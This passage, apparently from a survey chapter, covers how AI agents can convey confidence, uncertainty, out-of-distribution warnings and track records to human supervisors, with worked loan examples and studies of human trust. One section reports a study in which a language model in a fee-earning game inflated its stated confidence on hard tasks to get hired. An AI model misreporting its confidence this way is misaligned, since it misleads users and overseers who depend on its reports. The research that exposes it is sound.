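A third approach is to train the agent to state better figures. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter agent state, at every step of a simulated household task, its confidence that the attempt would eventually succeed. Once the outcome was known, each figure earned a reward of

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²,

where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected reward is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)², which is highest when *c* equals *p*. With a true chance of 20%, for example, stating 20% earns 0.84 on average and stating 90% earns 0.35. Training also rewarded success at the task and added a small term to keep the figures from collapsing to 0 or 1.

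The ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, and the agent succeeded about as often as before. Hathidara attributes much of this fall to the agent learning that it usually fails. Its average stated confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. Better evidence of improvement comes from the first three steps of each attempt, where the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

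Hathidara then separated two abilities that this number combines: predicting which tasks the agent is likely to fail, and detecting when a particular attempt is going badly. The improvement was in the first. The trained agent's confidence distinguished good from bad attempts at the same household task no more reliably than before. In a second environment of text-based games, confidence became slightly better at distinguishing them over the first three steps. Such a figure is more useful to a supervisor for deciding which tasks to hand over than for deciding when to interrupt.

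### When the agent gains by inflating its confidence

These methods assume that the agent reports its best estimate. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. The user can also do the task personally, which always works but takes more effort. Let *r* be the value of a finished task, *e* the cost of the user's effort and *c* the agent's fee. Delegating is worth *r* × *p* − *c* on average, where *p* is the agent's chance of success, and doing the task personally is worth *r* − *e*. The user should therefore delegate when

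*p* > 1 − (*e* − *c*) / *r*.

If a finished task is worth £100, the effort costs £40 and the fee is £10, the threshold is 70%.

Each task is either easy or hard for the agent. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of success on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones. It knows which kind it faces and reports high or low confidence. The user does not know whether the agent is honest and always reports truthfully, or strategic and maximises its fees. The user learns whether the agent succeeds at a task only by delegating it.

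Arghal and colleagues prove that truthful reporting by the strategic agent is not an equilibrium (a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour) in a two-round game. If the user expected every report to be truthful, they would blame bad luck when the agent failed after reporting high confidence. The agent could therefore report high confidence on a hard task and collect the fee without damaging its reputation.

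How much the agent inflates depends on its reputation. If the user would go on trusting it after a failure, it always reports high confidence. If one failure would end that trust, the agent has to weigh this fee against the next. Let δ be the weight it puts on the present fee and 1 − δ the weight on the next one. Inflating gains δ × *c* now and, with the 70% chance that a hard task fails, loses (1 − δ) × *c* later. Full inflation pays when

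δ / (1 − δ) > 0.7,

which includes an agent that values both fees equally. A more patient agent inflates on only some hard tasks. The model also allows the opposite distortion, in which the agent understates its confidence, but only if the user thinks that honest agents are a minority.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task, so a false report could not be an honest mistake. Across 100 combinations of reputation and patience, the model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and hardly ever understated its confidence on easy ones. Where the theory predicts that the agent will overstate its confidence on every hard task, the model did so on only 72%, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

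In a further test, the model had to estimate its own chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. When asked directly, outside the game, it stated an average confidence of 82% and was right 73% of the time. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 10 to 19 percentage points. Separation worsened as well as calibration, with the difference between its average confidence in right answers and in wrong ones falling from 0.285 to 0.139. Of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence, 87% were right outside the game and 74% inside it.

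In these experiments, a formula stood in for the user, and the game gave the agent an explicit incentive to be hired. Whether agents in real use have such an incentive depends on how companies train and charge for them. Arghal and colleagues argue that the incentive need not be deliberate, because training on human feedback already rewards models for pleasing their users.

They also estimate that a user who takes the inflated reports at face value loses 68% of the benefit of being able to delegate to an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how often the agent inflates could recover less than a third of that loss by discounting its high reports. The user can't recover the rest because the agent often gives the same report for easy and hard tasks, and discounting doesn't distinguish between them.

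## Uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs

Two agents can both put the loan applicant's chance of repaying at 62% with very different amounts of evidence. One may have thousands of records of similar applicants, of whom 62% repaid, while the other has only a handful and reaches 62% by combining several different estimates that fit those records about equally well. An officer can tell the two cases apart by also seeing each agent's uncertainty, which is its estimate of how much it does not know.

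### Chance and lack of knowledge

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world. For example, loan applicants with identical files do not all repay, and more files of the same kind would not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce.

A common way to estimate the two parts is to train several models on different random samples of the same records and see how far they disagree. Suppose the bank retrains its loan agent five times, and the five versions give this applicant a 0.35, 0.50, 0.62, 0.75 and 0.88 chance of repaying. The average is 0.62. If repayment counts as 1 and default as 0, the variance of the outcome splits exactly into two terms:

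*m*(1 − *m*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p* between models,

where *p* is one model's probability and *m* is the average over all five. The first term on the right is chance and the second is disagreement. The table compares these five models with five others that all give 0.62.

| | Models that disagree | Models that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total variance | 0.236 | 0.236 |
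| Chance (aleatoric) | 0.201 | 0.236 |
| Disagreement (epistemic) | 0.034 | 0 |

The first column is 0.001 short because of rounding. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the same division in terms of entropy, a measure of spread that is zero for an outcome that is certain and one bit for a coin toss. The disagreeing models have 0.96 bits in total, 0.85 from chance and 0.11 from disagreement. Both versions make the disagreement look small, although one of the five models would have refused the loan. An officer would probably learn more from the range, 35% to 88%, than from either figure.

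If the officer has to decide now and has no reason to prefer one model to another, the disagreement should not affect the decision, because the average is 62% in both columns. The disagreement matters if the officer can wait for more information. Suppose that records from other branches would show which of the five models is right. The agent would then recommend refusal if that model gave 35%, approval if it gave 62% or more, and either if it gave 50%. Its recommendation would be right with probability (0.65 + 0.50 + 0.62 + 0.75 + 0.88) / 5 = 68%, instead of 62%. For the five models that agree, the same records would leave this probability at 62%.

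Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends partly on the agent's inputs. The loan formula has no input for whether the applicant is about to lose their job, so this agent has to treat a coming redundancy as chance, even though a loan officer could find out by phoning the employer. High aleatoric uncertainty is therefore a reason to look for a new kind of information, while high epistemic uncertainty is a reason to look for more cases of the same kind or a colleague who has seen some.

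### Flagging an unfamiliar input

Retrained models can also agree because they all extrapolate in the same way. Suppose another applicant earns 200 thousand, has missed six payments and has spent three years in the job, while nobody in the bank's records earns more than 90 thousand or has missed more than four payments. The formula gives a score of −1 + 10 − 4.8 + 0.6 = 4.8, which corresponds to a 99% chance of repaying. This score comes from extending a line fitted to ordinary incomes far beyond any income in the data. Retraining would change the weights slightly, but every version would probably still count income heavily in the applicant's favour, so all five could give a figure near 99%.

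An out-of-distribution detector ignores the answer and checks how far the input lies from the training data. A simple one for the loan agent works as follows:

1. It takes the average and the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of each input in the training records. Suppose the averages are 45 thousand, 1 missed payment and 5 years, and the standard deviations are 15 thousand, 1 and 4.
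2. It converts each of the applicant's inputs into a number of standard deviations from the average. The original applicant is at 0.33, 1 and −0.5, and the high earner at 10.3, 5 and −0.5.
3. It combines these into one distance, the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives 1.2 for the original applicant and 11.5 for the high earner.
4. It compares the distance with a threshold, which the bank chooses by measuring applicants it kept out of the training data. If 95% of them lie within 2.8, the detector flags anyone beyond 2.8.

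Detectors for images and text can apply the same steps to a model's internal activations instead of to named inputs.

The threshold sets the rate of false alarms. Among 1,000 applications, of which 10 are unfamiliar, this detector would flag all 10 and about 50 ordinary ones. Officers may stop reading the warnings if five in six are false alarms. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more of the unfamiliar cases.

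The agent can also be right about an unfamiliar input. Someone with 40 years in the same job is far from the average, and the formula counts this in their favour, probably correctly. It is worse when the agent is wrong about a familiar input. In a recession, many applicants who would once have repaid may default, though their files look the same as before. The original applicant would still be at a distance of 1.2, and the agent would still give 62%. The detector only compares inputs with past inputs, so it cannot detect a change in how inputs lead to outcomes.

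Cancro and colleagues still put this information near the top of their recommendations. They reason that agents in use often go wrong because the training data did not represent the conditions of use, so a supervisor most needs messages that reveal such a mismatch. They consider a high confidence figure useless if the agent also reports that the input is probably out-of-distribution. They are right in the sense that the bank's record of past confidence figures no longer supports the agent's 99%. That figure could still be close to the truth, but neither the agent nor the officer has evidence that it is.

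### Sets of answers with a guaranteed coverage rate

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a set of possible answers. It guarantees that the sets contain the right answer at a rate the bank chooses, such as 90%, even if the agent's probabilities are badly calibrated.

The bank starts with 99 past applicants whose outcomes it knows and whom it left out of training. Each applicant's score is 1 minus the probability that the agent gave to the actual outcome. If the agent gave an 80% chance of repaying, the score is 0.20 for an applicant who repaid and 0.80 for one who defaulted. The bank sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as its cutoff. With *n* past cases and a permitted miss rate α, the cutoff is the score in position (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

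Suppose the cutoff is 0.65. For a new applicant, the agent keeps every outcome with a score of 0.65 or less, which means every outcome it gives at least a 35% chance. The original applicant has a 62% chance of repaying and a 38% chance of defaulting, so the set contains both outcomes. For an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying, the set contains only "will repay".

The guarantee holds if the new applicant is drawn in the same way as the 99 past ones. The score for the true outcome is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it falls at or below the cutoff at least 90% of the time. A poor model has the same guarantee, but more of its sets contain both answers.

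An officer could easily misread such a set, because the 90% is an average over all applicants. The sets might contain the right answer for 95% of the easier three quarters of applicants but only 75% of the harder quarter. A set with one answer also doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of being right. Suppose that 40% of applicants get a set with both answers, which always includes the right one. If 10% of all sets miss the right answer, those misses all fall among the other 60% of applicants, so one in six of the single answers is wrong.

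The counting argument also fails when the new case comes from a different population. The formula gives the high earner with six missed payments a 99% chance of repaying, so the method returns the single answer "will repay", which looks more certain than any other result it could return. Lin and colleagues point out a similar problem for agents that act over many steps. Each step depends on the ones before it, so past and present steps are not interchangeable draws, and the standard guarantee does not hold from step to step.

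### Pilots with an icing aid

Cancro and colleagues illustrate this kind of information with a flight-simulator experiment from McGuirl and Sarter's *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006). The experiment used a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and respond to ice, which can make an aircraft stall. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other also saw its confidence, updated continually.

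The pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is better evidence than most studies of such displays offer, because the participants were experts and the outcome was a failure that pilots fear.

It is less clear what the display measured. Cancro and colleagues describe it as how closely the current case matched the training data, which is why they file the study under uncertainty. But Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, quotes McGuirl and Sarter's definition of system confidence as "an accurate system-generated prediction of its own accuracy". By that definition, the display showed confidence. Price also finds that McGuirl and Sarter do not clearly define how they varied the figure,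 so closeness to the training data may have played some part in it. On the available description, the experiment supports showing pilots a confidence figure that changes from case to case, but gives little support to the separate claim that warnings about unfamiliar inputs help.

According to Price, the first group knew that the aid was right 70% of the time, while the second saw a line graph of the aid's confidence on the current trial and the previous four. The graph's benefit could have come partly from showing those earlier trials. The pilots were also supposed to watch a panel for equipment failures, but both groups missed every failure, so the experiment cannot show whether the graph took attention away from other work.

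In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) told 41 students that an aid's confidence reflected how well an image matched a stored template of an enemy target. The students saw each simulated radar image for one second, then saw the aid's confidence, and then decided whether a target was present. A poor match was evidence that there was no target, not that the image was unfamiliar. When the aid's confidence was 75%, 50% or 25%, a target was present in that percentage of trials, so the confidence worked as a calibrated probability.

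The students followed the aid's stated confidence. With clear images, they reported a target in about 18 of 24 trials at 75% confidence and 8 of 24 at 25%. Spain and Bliss also found that the chance of reporting a target in an image without one rose from 26% to 63%. They compare this to automation bias, in which people rely on an aid's output instead of looking for themselves. But a good decision-maker would also show some increase, because an unclear image is more likely to contain a target when three in four images do. The same figures imply that the students were right in about 17 of the 24 trials at 75% confidence, whereas they would have been right in 18 if they had reported a target every time.

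In Price's own experiment, a system advised people on choosing a prescription drug plan and displayed its confidence in several forms. None of the displays changed trust or performance compared with not showing confidence. Price suggests that one more number may not help when a task already takes all of a person's attention, as comparing many plans on many attributes does. Unlike the people choosing plans, the pilots could see whether their first response to the ice was working, and the confidence display may have helped them decide when to abandon that response.

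### The spread of meanings in repeated answers

Splitting uncertainty by retraining is seldom practical for a large language model, which the developer trains once at great expense. Lin and colleagues explain that applying the formula to a single model makes the epistemic term zero, because there are no other models to compare it with. The calculation then attributes all the uncertainty to chance, even when it comes from a lack of knowledge. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as training several small add-ons to one model and comparing the results.

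A substitute that needs less computation uses the same repeated answers, grouped by meaning, that yield a confidence figure. It measures how widely the answers spread over the groups, usually by semantic entropy. To form the groups, a second model compares the answers in pairs and puts two together if each implies the other. A program then computes the entropy −Σ *q* log₂ *q*, where *q* is the share of answers in each group.

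If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. If seven agree and the other three agree on something else, it is 0.88 bits. If seven agree and the other three are all different, it is 1.36 bits. The confidence figure, the share of the most common answer, is 70% in both of the last two cases, but the entropy shows whether the model has one serious alternative or is guessing more widely.

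A wide spread of answers may also come from an ambiguous question. If a user asks when "the bank" was founded without saying which bank, the model may give several answers, each correct for a different bank. One remedy is to write out each reading of the question and sample again. If the answers agree within each reading, the spread came from ambiguity and the supervisor should clarify the request. If they still disagree, the model probably lacks the fact and should look it up.

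Semantic entropy is far from perfect at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) cites an average AUROC of 0.79 for it over 30 combinations of model and task. Like any measure based on repeated answers, semantic entropy misses errors that the model makes every time, such as a false date learned from its training text.

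With agents, it is also hard to decide when two actions are the same. Two commands can be written differently and have the same effect, or differ by one character and delete different files. Lin and colleagues note that whether actions count as the same depends on their consequences in the particular task, which comparing their meanings does not capture. Running a long task ten times to compare the results also takes a lot of compute, and some actions cannot be repeated safely.

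### Five sources of uncertainty in an agent's work

Lin and colleagues classified 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and agents, with two people reading each paper. They kept the two classical parts of uncertainty and added three sources that arise when a model uses tools, acts over many steps or works with other agents.

| Source | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Chance or ambiguity in the task (aleatoric) | An instruction has several valid readings. | Ask the user to clarify. |
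| Lack of knowledge (epistemic) | The model's knowledge of a fact is missing or out of date. | Look the fact up or hand over the decision. |
| Tools and environment | Two search results contradict each other. | Repeat the query or check another source. |
| Accumulation over steps | The agent misreads a file early and builds on the mistake. | Go back, plan again or step in early. |
| Other agents | Several agents agree because they share the same error. | Weigh their claims and keep dissenting views. |

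The last column gives the best reason to tell a supervisor where the uncertainty comes from. A supervisor who hears only "I am 62% sure" can't tell whether to answer a question, check a source or undo the last five steps. The categories overlap. A noisy search result is a matter of chance from the agent's point of view at that moment, but the agent can reduce the uncertainty by searching again, which is supposed to be possible only with epistemic uncertainty. Authors also use the terms differently. Cancro and colleagues use "ambiguity" as another name for epistemic uncertainty, while Lin and colleagues count an ambiguous instruction as aleatoric.

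Accumulation across steps is the hardest source of uncertainty to quantify, even when the confidence for every step is calibrated. Lin and colleagues prove this with a coin-toss example in which an agent must succeed at two steps. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 50% per step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the two gives a 25% chance that the whole task succeeds. But the actual chance is 50% if both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, and zero if one step needs heads and the other needs tails.

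The 36% chance of completing 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, likewise assumes that errors are independent. The chance of completing all 20 is 95% if the errors all occur in the same attempts, and can be zero if no two occur in the same attempt. The proof assumes that the agent cannot repair a failed step.

Lin and colleagues therefore propose choosing fixed points in the task and checking separately at each one whether the agent's confidence in the whole task matches its success rate. Suppose an agent always gives itself a 60% chance of success. Of the attempts it rates early on, 70% succeed, but of those still running at step 40, only 30% do. If there are three early ratings for each late one, the success rate across all ratings is 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%, and the agent looks perfectly calibrated. But a supervisor who relied on the rating at step 40 would think success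 twice as likely as it is.

This pattern appeared in real records. In three experiments with four models and limits of up to 50 steps, pooling all the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the attempts. Errors at different steps were also related, so multiplying the figures for each step as if they were independent would have been wrong. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple baseline that used only the current step number, so a supervisor with a step counter and some past records would sometimes have done as well as one who asked the agent.

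A supervisor who knows that an attempt will probably fail may still not know whether stepping in would help. The task may be impossible, in which case interrupting saves only time, or the agent may have made one mistake that the supervisor could correct. Lin and colleagues define the intervention advantage as the difference between the expected results of intervening and of letting the agent carry on. Supervisors would most like to know this quantity, but researchers do not yet have standard ways to estimate or test it.

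### Saying how uncertain the model is

Yona and colleagues argue that language models should express the uncertainty they actually have. Their argument is about short factual questions that a model answers from memory. They believe models have become more accurate on these questions mainly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognising which facts they don't know. They conjecture that models' ability to recognise what they don't know may be inherently limited.

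If so, a model can avoid errors only by withholding many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong on 25% of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by declining to answer when its confidence is low, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found for realistic factual questions, it would still have to withhold about 28%. That share falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

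They propose that the model should answer and say how sure it is. They call a statement of uncertainty faithful if it matches the model's intrinsic uncertainty, which is how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. A model that would contradict itself four times in ten should hedge. Hedging every answer equally would not be faithful, because the model should not hedge an answer it would always repeat. In earlier work, Yona and colleagues found that leading models usually sounded sure even when their answers to the same question conflicted.

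Developers can check whether a model meets this goal without knowing the right answers, because both the wording and the variation come from the model. For the same reason, meeting the goal doesn't show a supervisor whether an answer is right. The loan formula never varies its answer, so a faithful statement would report no intrinsic uncertainty, however likely the formula is to be wrong. Yona and colleagues accept that some errors will remain where a model is consistently wrong. They call these "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge can fix them. A supervisor who reads "I am sure" from a faithful model learns that the answer is stable, but still needs past results to know how often stable answers are right.

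Some researchers think that models already hold better information about truth than current methods can extract, so better methods would reduce the need for hedged answers. Yona and colleagues doubt that this holds for rare facts, since probes that detect false statements on one kind of question often fail on another. Others object that users prefer decisive answers, but a model can mark a single doubtful date or line of code and leave the rest plain. It is hard to predict how users will respond to expressed uncertainty. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* cites one study in which showing high uncertainty about a system's inputs significantly reduced trust in the system, and another in which a confidence percentage had little effect on people who also knew the system's overall accuracy.

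Yona and colleagues think the case is stronger for agents with access to search. An agent that cannot tell what it knows will look up facts it already has, or fail to look up those it lacks. It also has no basis for weighing a dubious web page against its own knowledge. Tests that score only the final answer can miss this fault, because a good search engine makes up for it until a search fails or returns something false.

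Training a model to express its uncertainty faithfully is difficult. Developers teach hedging with example answers, but an example that says "I don't know" becomes wrong once the model has learned the fact, and then trains it to express doubt it does not have. Later training to make models helpful tends to make them overconfident again. A model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. It would then look suitably cautious in most tests, even though its hedges depended on the wording of the question rather than on whether it knew the answer.

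## The agent's past performance

The most direct way to learn how often an agent is right is to count its successes on relevant past cases. If someone other than the agent marks the answers, an overconfident agent cannot inflate the count. Cancro and colleagues found four forms of historic performance in the research they surveyed:

- Overall accuracy, such as "the agent has an accuracy of about 87%".
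- Accuracy on similar inputs, such as "the agent is right 8 times out of 10 in cases like this one".
- A comparison with peers, such as "one in three of your colleagues sold at the recommended price".
- An outcome rate for a group, such as "58% of people aged 18 to 29 reoffended".

Only the first two measure the agent's success. The third describes what other people did with a recommendation, and the two colleagues who ignored the price may have been wrong. The fourth describes defendants, not the agent, but it gives a useful baseline. Someone who predicted that every defendant aged 18 to 29 would reoffend would be right 58% of the time, so an agent that is right 60% of the time for that group adds very little.

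### Choosing the comparison group

The loan agent has been right on 87% of all applications, but this applicant has missed two payments. Suppose the agent was right on only 128 of 200 past applicants (64%) who had missed two or more. Using 64% instead of 87% in the earlier odds calculation lowers the chance that approval is right from 74% to 43%, so the officer should refuse.

The officer could narrow the group further, to applicants who also have a similar income and a similar time in the job. These cases are more relevant, but there are fewer of them. A 95% interval shows how much precision this costs. It is a range calculated so that, over many samples, about 95% of such ranges contain the true rate. For *s* successes in *n* cases, one standard formula, the Wilson interval, is

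(*s* + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(*s*(*n* − *s*)/*n* + 0.96)) / (*n* + 3.84).

| Comparison group | Agent right | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 870 of 1,000 | 87% | 85% to 89% |
| Two or more missed payments | 128 of 200 | 64% | 57% to 70% |
| Also similar income and time in job | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |

Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many cases. The officer is right 70% of the time, which is at the top of the second interval, so the 200 cases are fairly clear evidence that the officer's judgement is better than the agent's. The ten cases are too few to show which is better, because the agent could be much worse than the officer or a good deal better.

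The bank can combine the two groups by counting the wider group's rate as some number of extra cases. If the 64% counts as 20 cases, the estimate for the narrow group is (6 + 0.64 × 20) / (10 + 20), or 63%. The more success rates vary between narrow groups, the fewer cases the wider group's rate should count as.

Every applicant belongs to many groups, and someone who searches through enough of them will find one where the agent did badly by chance. If the agent is right 87% of the time on every kind of applicant, and the bank sorts 200 records into 20 groups of ten, there is a 47% chance that at least one group will have six or fewer right answers. The bank should therefore choose its groups before looking at the results, using features it has reason to think matter.

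The group should also include only cases in which the agent made the same recommendation. Among the 200 applicants, the agent might have recommended refusal for 150 and been right on 103, and recommended approval for 50 and been right on 25. The officer has to judge an approval, so the relevant figure would be the agent's 50% accuracy on approvals.

### What makes a record misleading

The bank can check all 200 recommendations only if it lent to all 200 people, perhaps before it started using the agent. Once it follows the agent's advice, it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If the next 200 applicants are similar, the bank will make 50 loans and see 25 repaid, so the agent's accuracy could be anything from 12.5%, if all 150 refusals were wrong, to 87.5%, if they were all right.

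Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Loans that officers granted against the agent's advice only partly make up for the missing outcomes, because the officers presumably saw something promising in those applicants. Judged by those loans, the agent's refusals would look worse than they are. A bank could instead lend to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but it would have to pay for the defaults.

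Records also go out of date. A loan may take years to repay, so the bank's evidence always comes from earlier economic conditions. Counting only recent cases makes the record more relevant but shorter, the same trade-off as with a narrower group. For agents that use software tools, conditions can change within days. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that organisations move databases and change data formats after a test, and recommends repeating tests at regular intervals.

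A new model version is in effect a new agent, because it may have the same average accuracy as the old one but fail on different cases. Even a small change to an agent's instructions can alter its behaviour. A bank can test a new scoring formula on old applications in seconds, but testing a language-model agent on old tasks is harder because the websites involved may have changed and the model may have seen the answers in training.

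Human correction can make an agent look more reliable than it is. Suppose 95 of an agent's 100 code changes work in use, but reviewers first repaired 25 of those 95. The agent alone succeeded on at most 70. A company that took 95% as the agent's own success rate might stop the reviews that made that rate possible. Rabanser and colleagues describe human review as a backstop that has let coding assistants spread despite imperfect reliability. To measure the agent's own performance, the company has to keep a copy of what the agent proposed before anyone edited it.

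Finally, the marking may be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues left these tasks out, the agents looked better calibrated, because some confident right answers on the faulty tasks had been marked wrong.

### How people respond to a stated accuracy

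*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants predicted whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their date again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

In the first experiment, 1,994 people judged 40 cases. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy, and others read that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on a large set of earlier cases. The model's predictions were the same for everyone. After 20 cases, participants learned their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

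Before this feedback, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its prediction more often than the others. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in switching before the feedback and about 1% after it. Paying some participants 10 cents for each right answer made no detectable difference.

The second experiment, with 757 people, varied how often participants saw the model get cases right. When it was right on all of the first 20 cases, people followed it more if its stated accuracy was 90% than if it was 60%. When it was right on only 11 of the 20, the stated accuracy made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, with 1,042 people, observed accuracy affected reliance whatever the stated accuracy was. Stated accuracy also affected reliance, even after the model had performed poorly, perhaps because the gap between the stated figures was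 wider (50% against 90%).

People did not always follow a model less after it did worse than its stated accuracy. In the first experiment, people who were told that the model was 95% accurate and then saw it achieve 80% agreed with it more often afterwards. Yin and colleagues think that participants compared the model's performance with their own, and only 3.4% had done as well as the model. The exception was a model with a stated accuracy of 90% that was right only 55% of the time. Participants who had done even worse than that did not follow it significantly more.

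Participants were partly right to give the first 20 cases so much weight. For 11 right out of 20, the 95% confidence interval is 34% to 74%, which is good evidence against a stated 90%. But for 16 out of 20, it is 58% to 92%, which fits both 60% and 90%. Participants who saw 16 right should have kept relying on the stated figure, which came from 500 cases, unless they thought the new cases were different. Yin and colleagues warn that a few early mistakes can turn people against an accurate model.

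In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) gave 1,224 people the same task and also showed them the model's confidence. After the feedback, raising the model's observed accuracy from 55% to 95% increased how often people switched to its prediction by 0.75 standard deviations, and raising its stated accuracy from 60% to 90% increased it by 0.19. Higher confidence had no reliable effect on switching, although it made people say that the prediction was more likely to be right.

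This seems to conflict with the census experiment described earlier, in which people followed the model more when its confidence was above 80%. But each of Rechkemmer and Yin's participants saw either only low confidence (50% to 80%) or only high confidence (80% to 100%), so they had little chance to use confidence for its main purpose, telling one case from another.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people do not know how good an AI adviser is. They gave 545 people transcripts of a 1950s game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could change their own. The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five.

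| AI's accuracy | Switched when accuracy was hidden | Switched when accuracy was disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% |

When people weren't shown the figure, they expected all three advisers to be about 60% accurate. Those with the least accurate adviser ended up 5 percentage points less accurate than their own first guesses, and showing the figure prevented this loss. However, the figure was exact for the five cases at hand, and a real record is never exact for the cases a person is about to judge.

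With the best adviser, which was right 60% of the time, people's accuracy rose by about 10 points whether or not they were told how accurate it was. Their first guesses were right 37% of the time and their final answers 46% to 48%, so they would have done much better by always following the AI. On average they were about 60% confident in their own guesses, so an AI with 60% accuracy seemed no better than they were. To use a stated accuracy well, people also need to know how often they are right themselves. Yin and colleagues suggest having people make some predictions of their own before they use a model.

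People can also infer an agent's quality from its answers. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), participants agreed more with a 90% accurate model than with a 60% accurate one, even when they were falsely told that the better model was 60% accurate. But *To Err Is AI!* (2024) cites a finding by Lu and Yin that when nobody has stated an AI's accuracy, people's reliance on it depends on how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. Agreement is a poor test of accuracy if people and the AI make the same errors.

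### Measuring the reliability of current agents

An average success rate can also hide how much an agent's results vary when it repeats a task. Suppose two agents each try ten tasks five times and succeed in 60% of attempts. The first always succeeds on six tasks and always fails on the other four. The second succeeds in three of five attempts at every task.

A supervisor can learn from the first agent's record which tasks to give it. The second agent's record doesn't help with this, but the supervisor can have that agent attempt a task several times. If each attempt has an independent 60% chance of success, at least one of five will succeed 99% of the time. This is useful only if someone can recognise the good result and the failures do no harm. If the agent is instead deciding on refunds for five customers with identical claims, it will treat all five correctly only 8% of the time.

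Rabanser and colleagues measure this as outcome consistency, the average over tasks of

(2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.04. With only five attempts per task, the measure is somewhat generous. An agent whose every attempt was a coin toss would score 0.2 on average, because some tasks would come out four to one or five to nil by luck.

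This is one of twelve measures that Rabanser and colleagues group under four headings. They applied the measures to 15 models on the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA.

| Property | How they measured it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | They ran each task five times and compared results, actions and costs. | Success varied between runs for all models. Agents chose similar actions but in a different order. |
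| Robustness | They made tools fail, changed data formats and reworded instructions. | Most models coped with failures and new formats, but many did worse when the wording changed. |
| Predictability | They asked agents for their confidence after each task and compared it with the results. | Calibration improved in newer models. Separation of successes from failures generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. |
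| Safety | A language model looked for broken rules and rated the harm. | Newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common fault. |

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much more than an overall score that combines the first three properties. That score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

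The newest models in the study date from April and May 2026, and developers have since replaced them. The τ-bench sample is also small, and repeating tasks doesn't enlarge it much. For example, an agent that always succeeds on 20 of the 26 tasks and always fails on the other six has 100 successes in 130 runs, but only 26 independent cases. The 95% interval for its success rate on similar tasks is therefore 58% to 89%, whereas 100 successes on 130 separate tasks would give 69% to 83%.

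Rabanser and colleagues suggest that users might calibrate their trust better if they saw the agent's measured reliability instead of its own statements of confidence, but they leave this as a question for research. There is some evidence that people need the help. In an experiment in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of participants given an overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. The overreliance rate in that group was 41%, compared with 28% among people whose AI was well calibrated.

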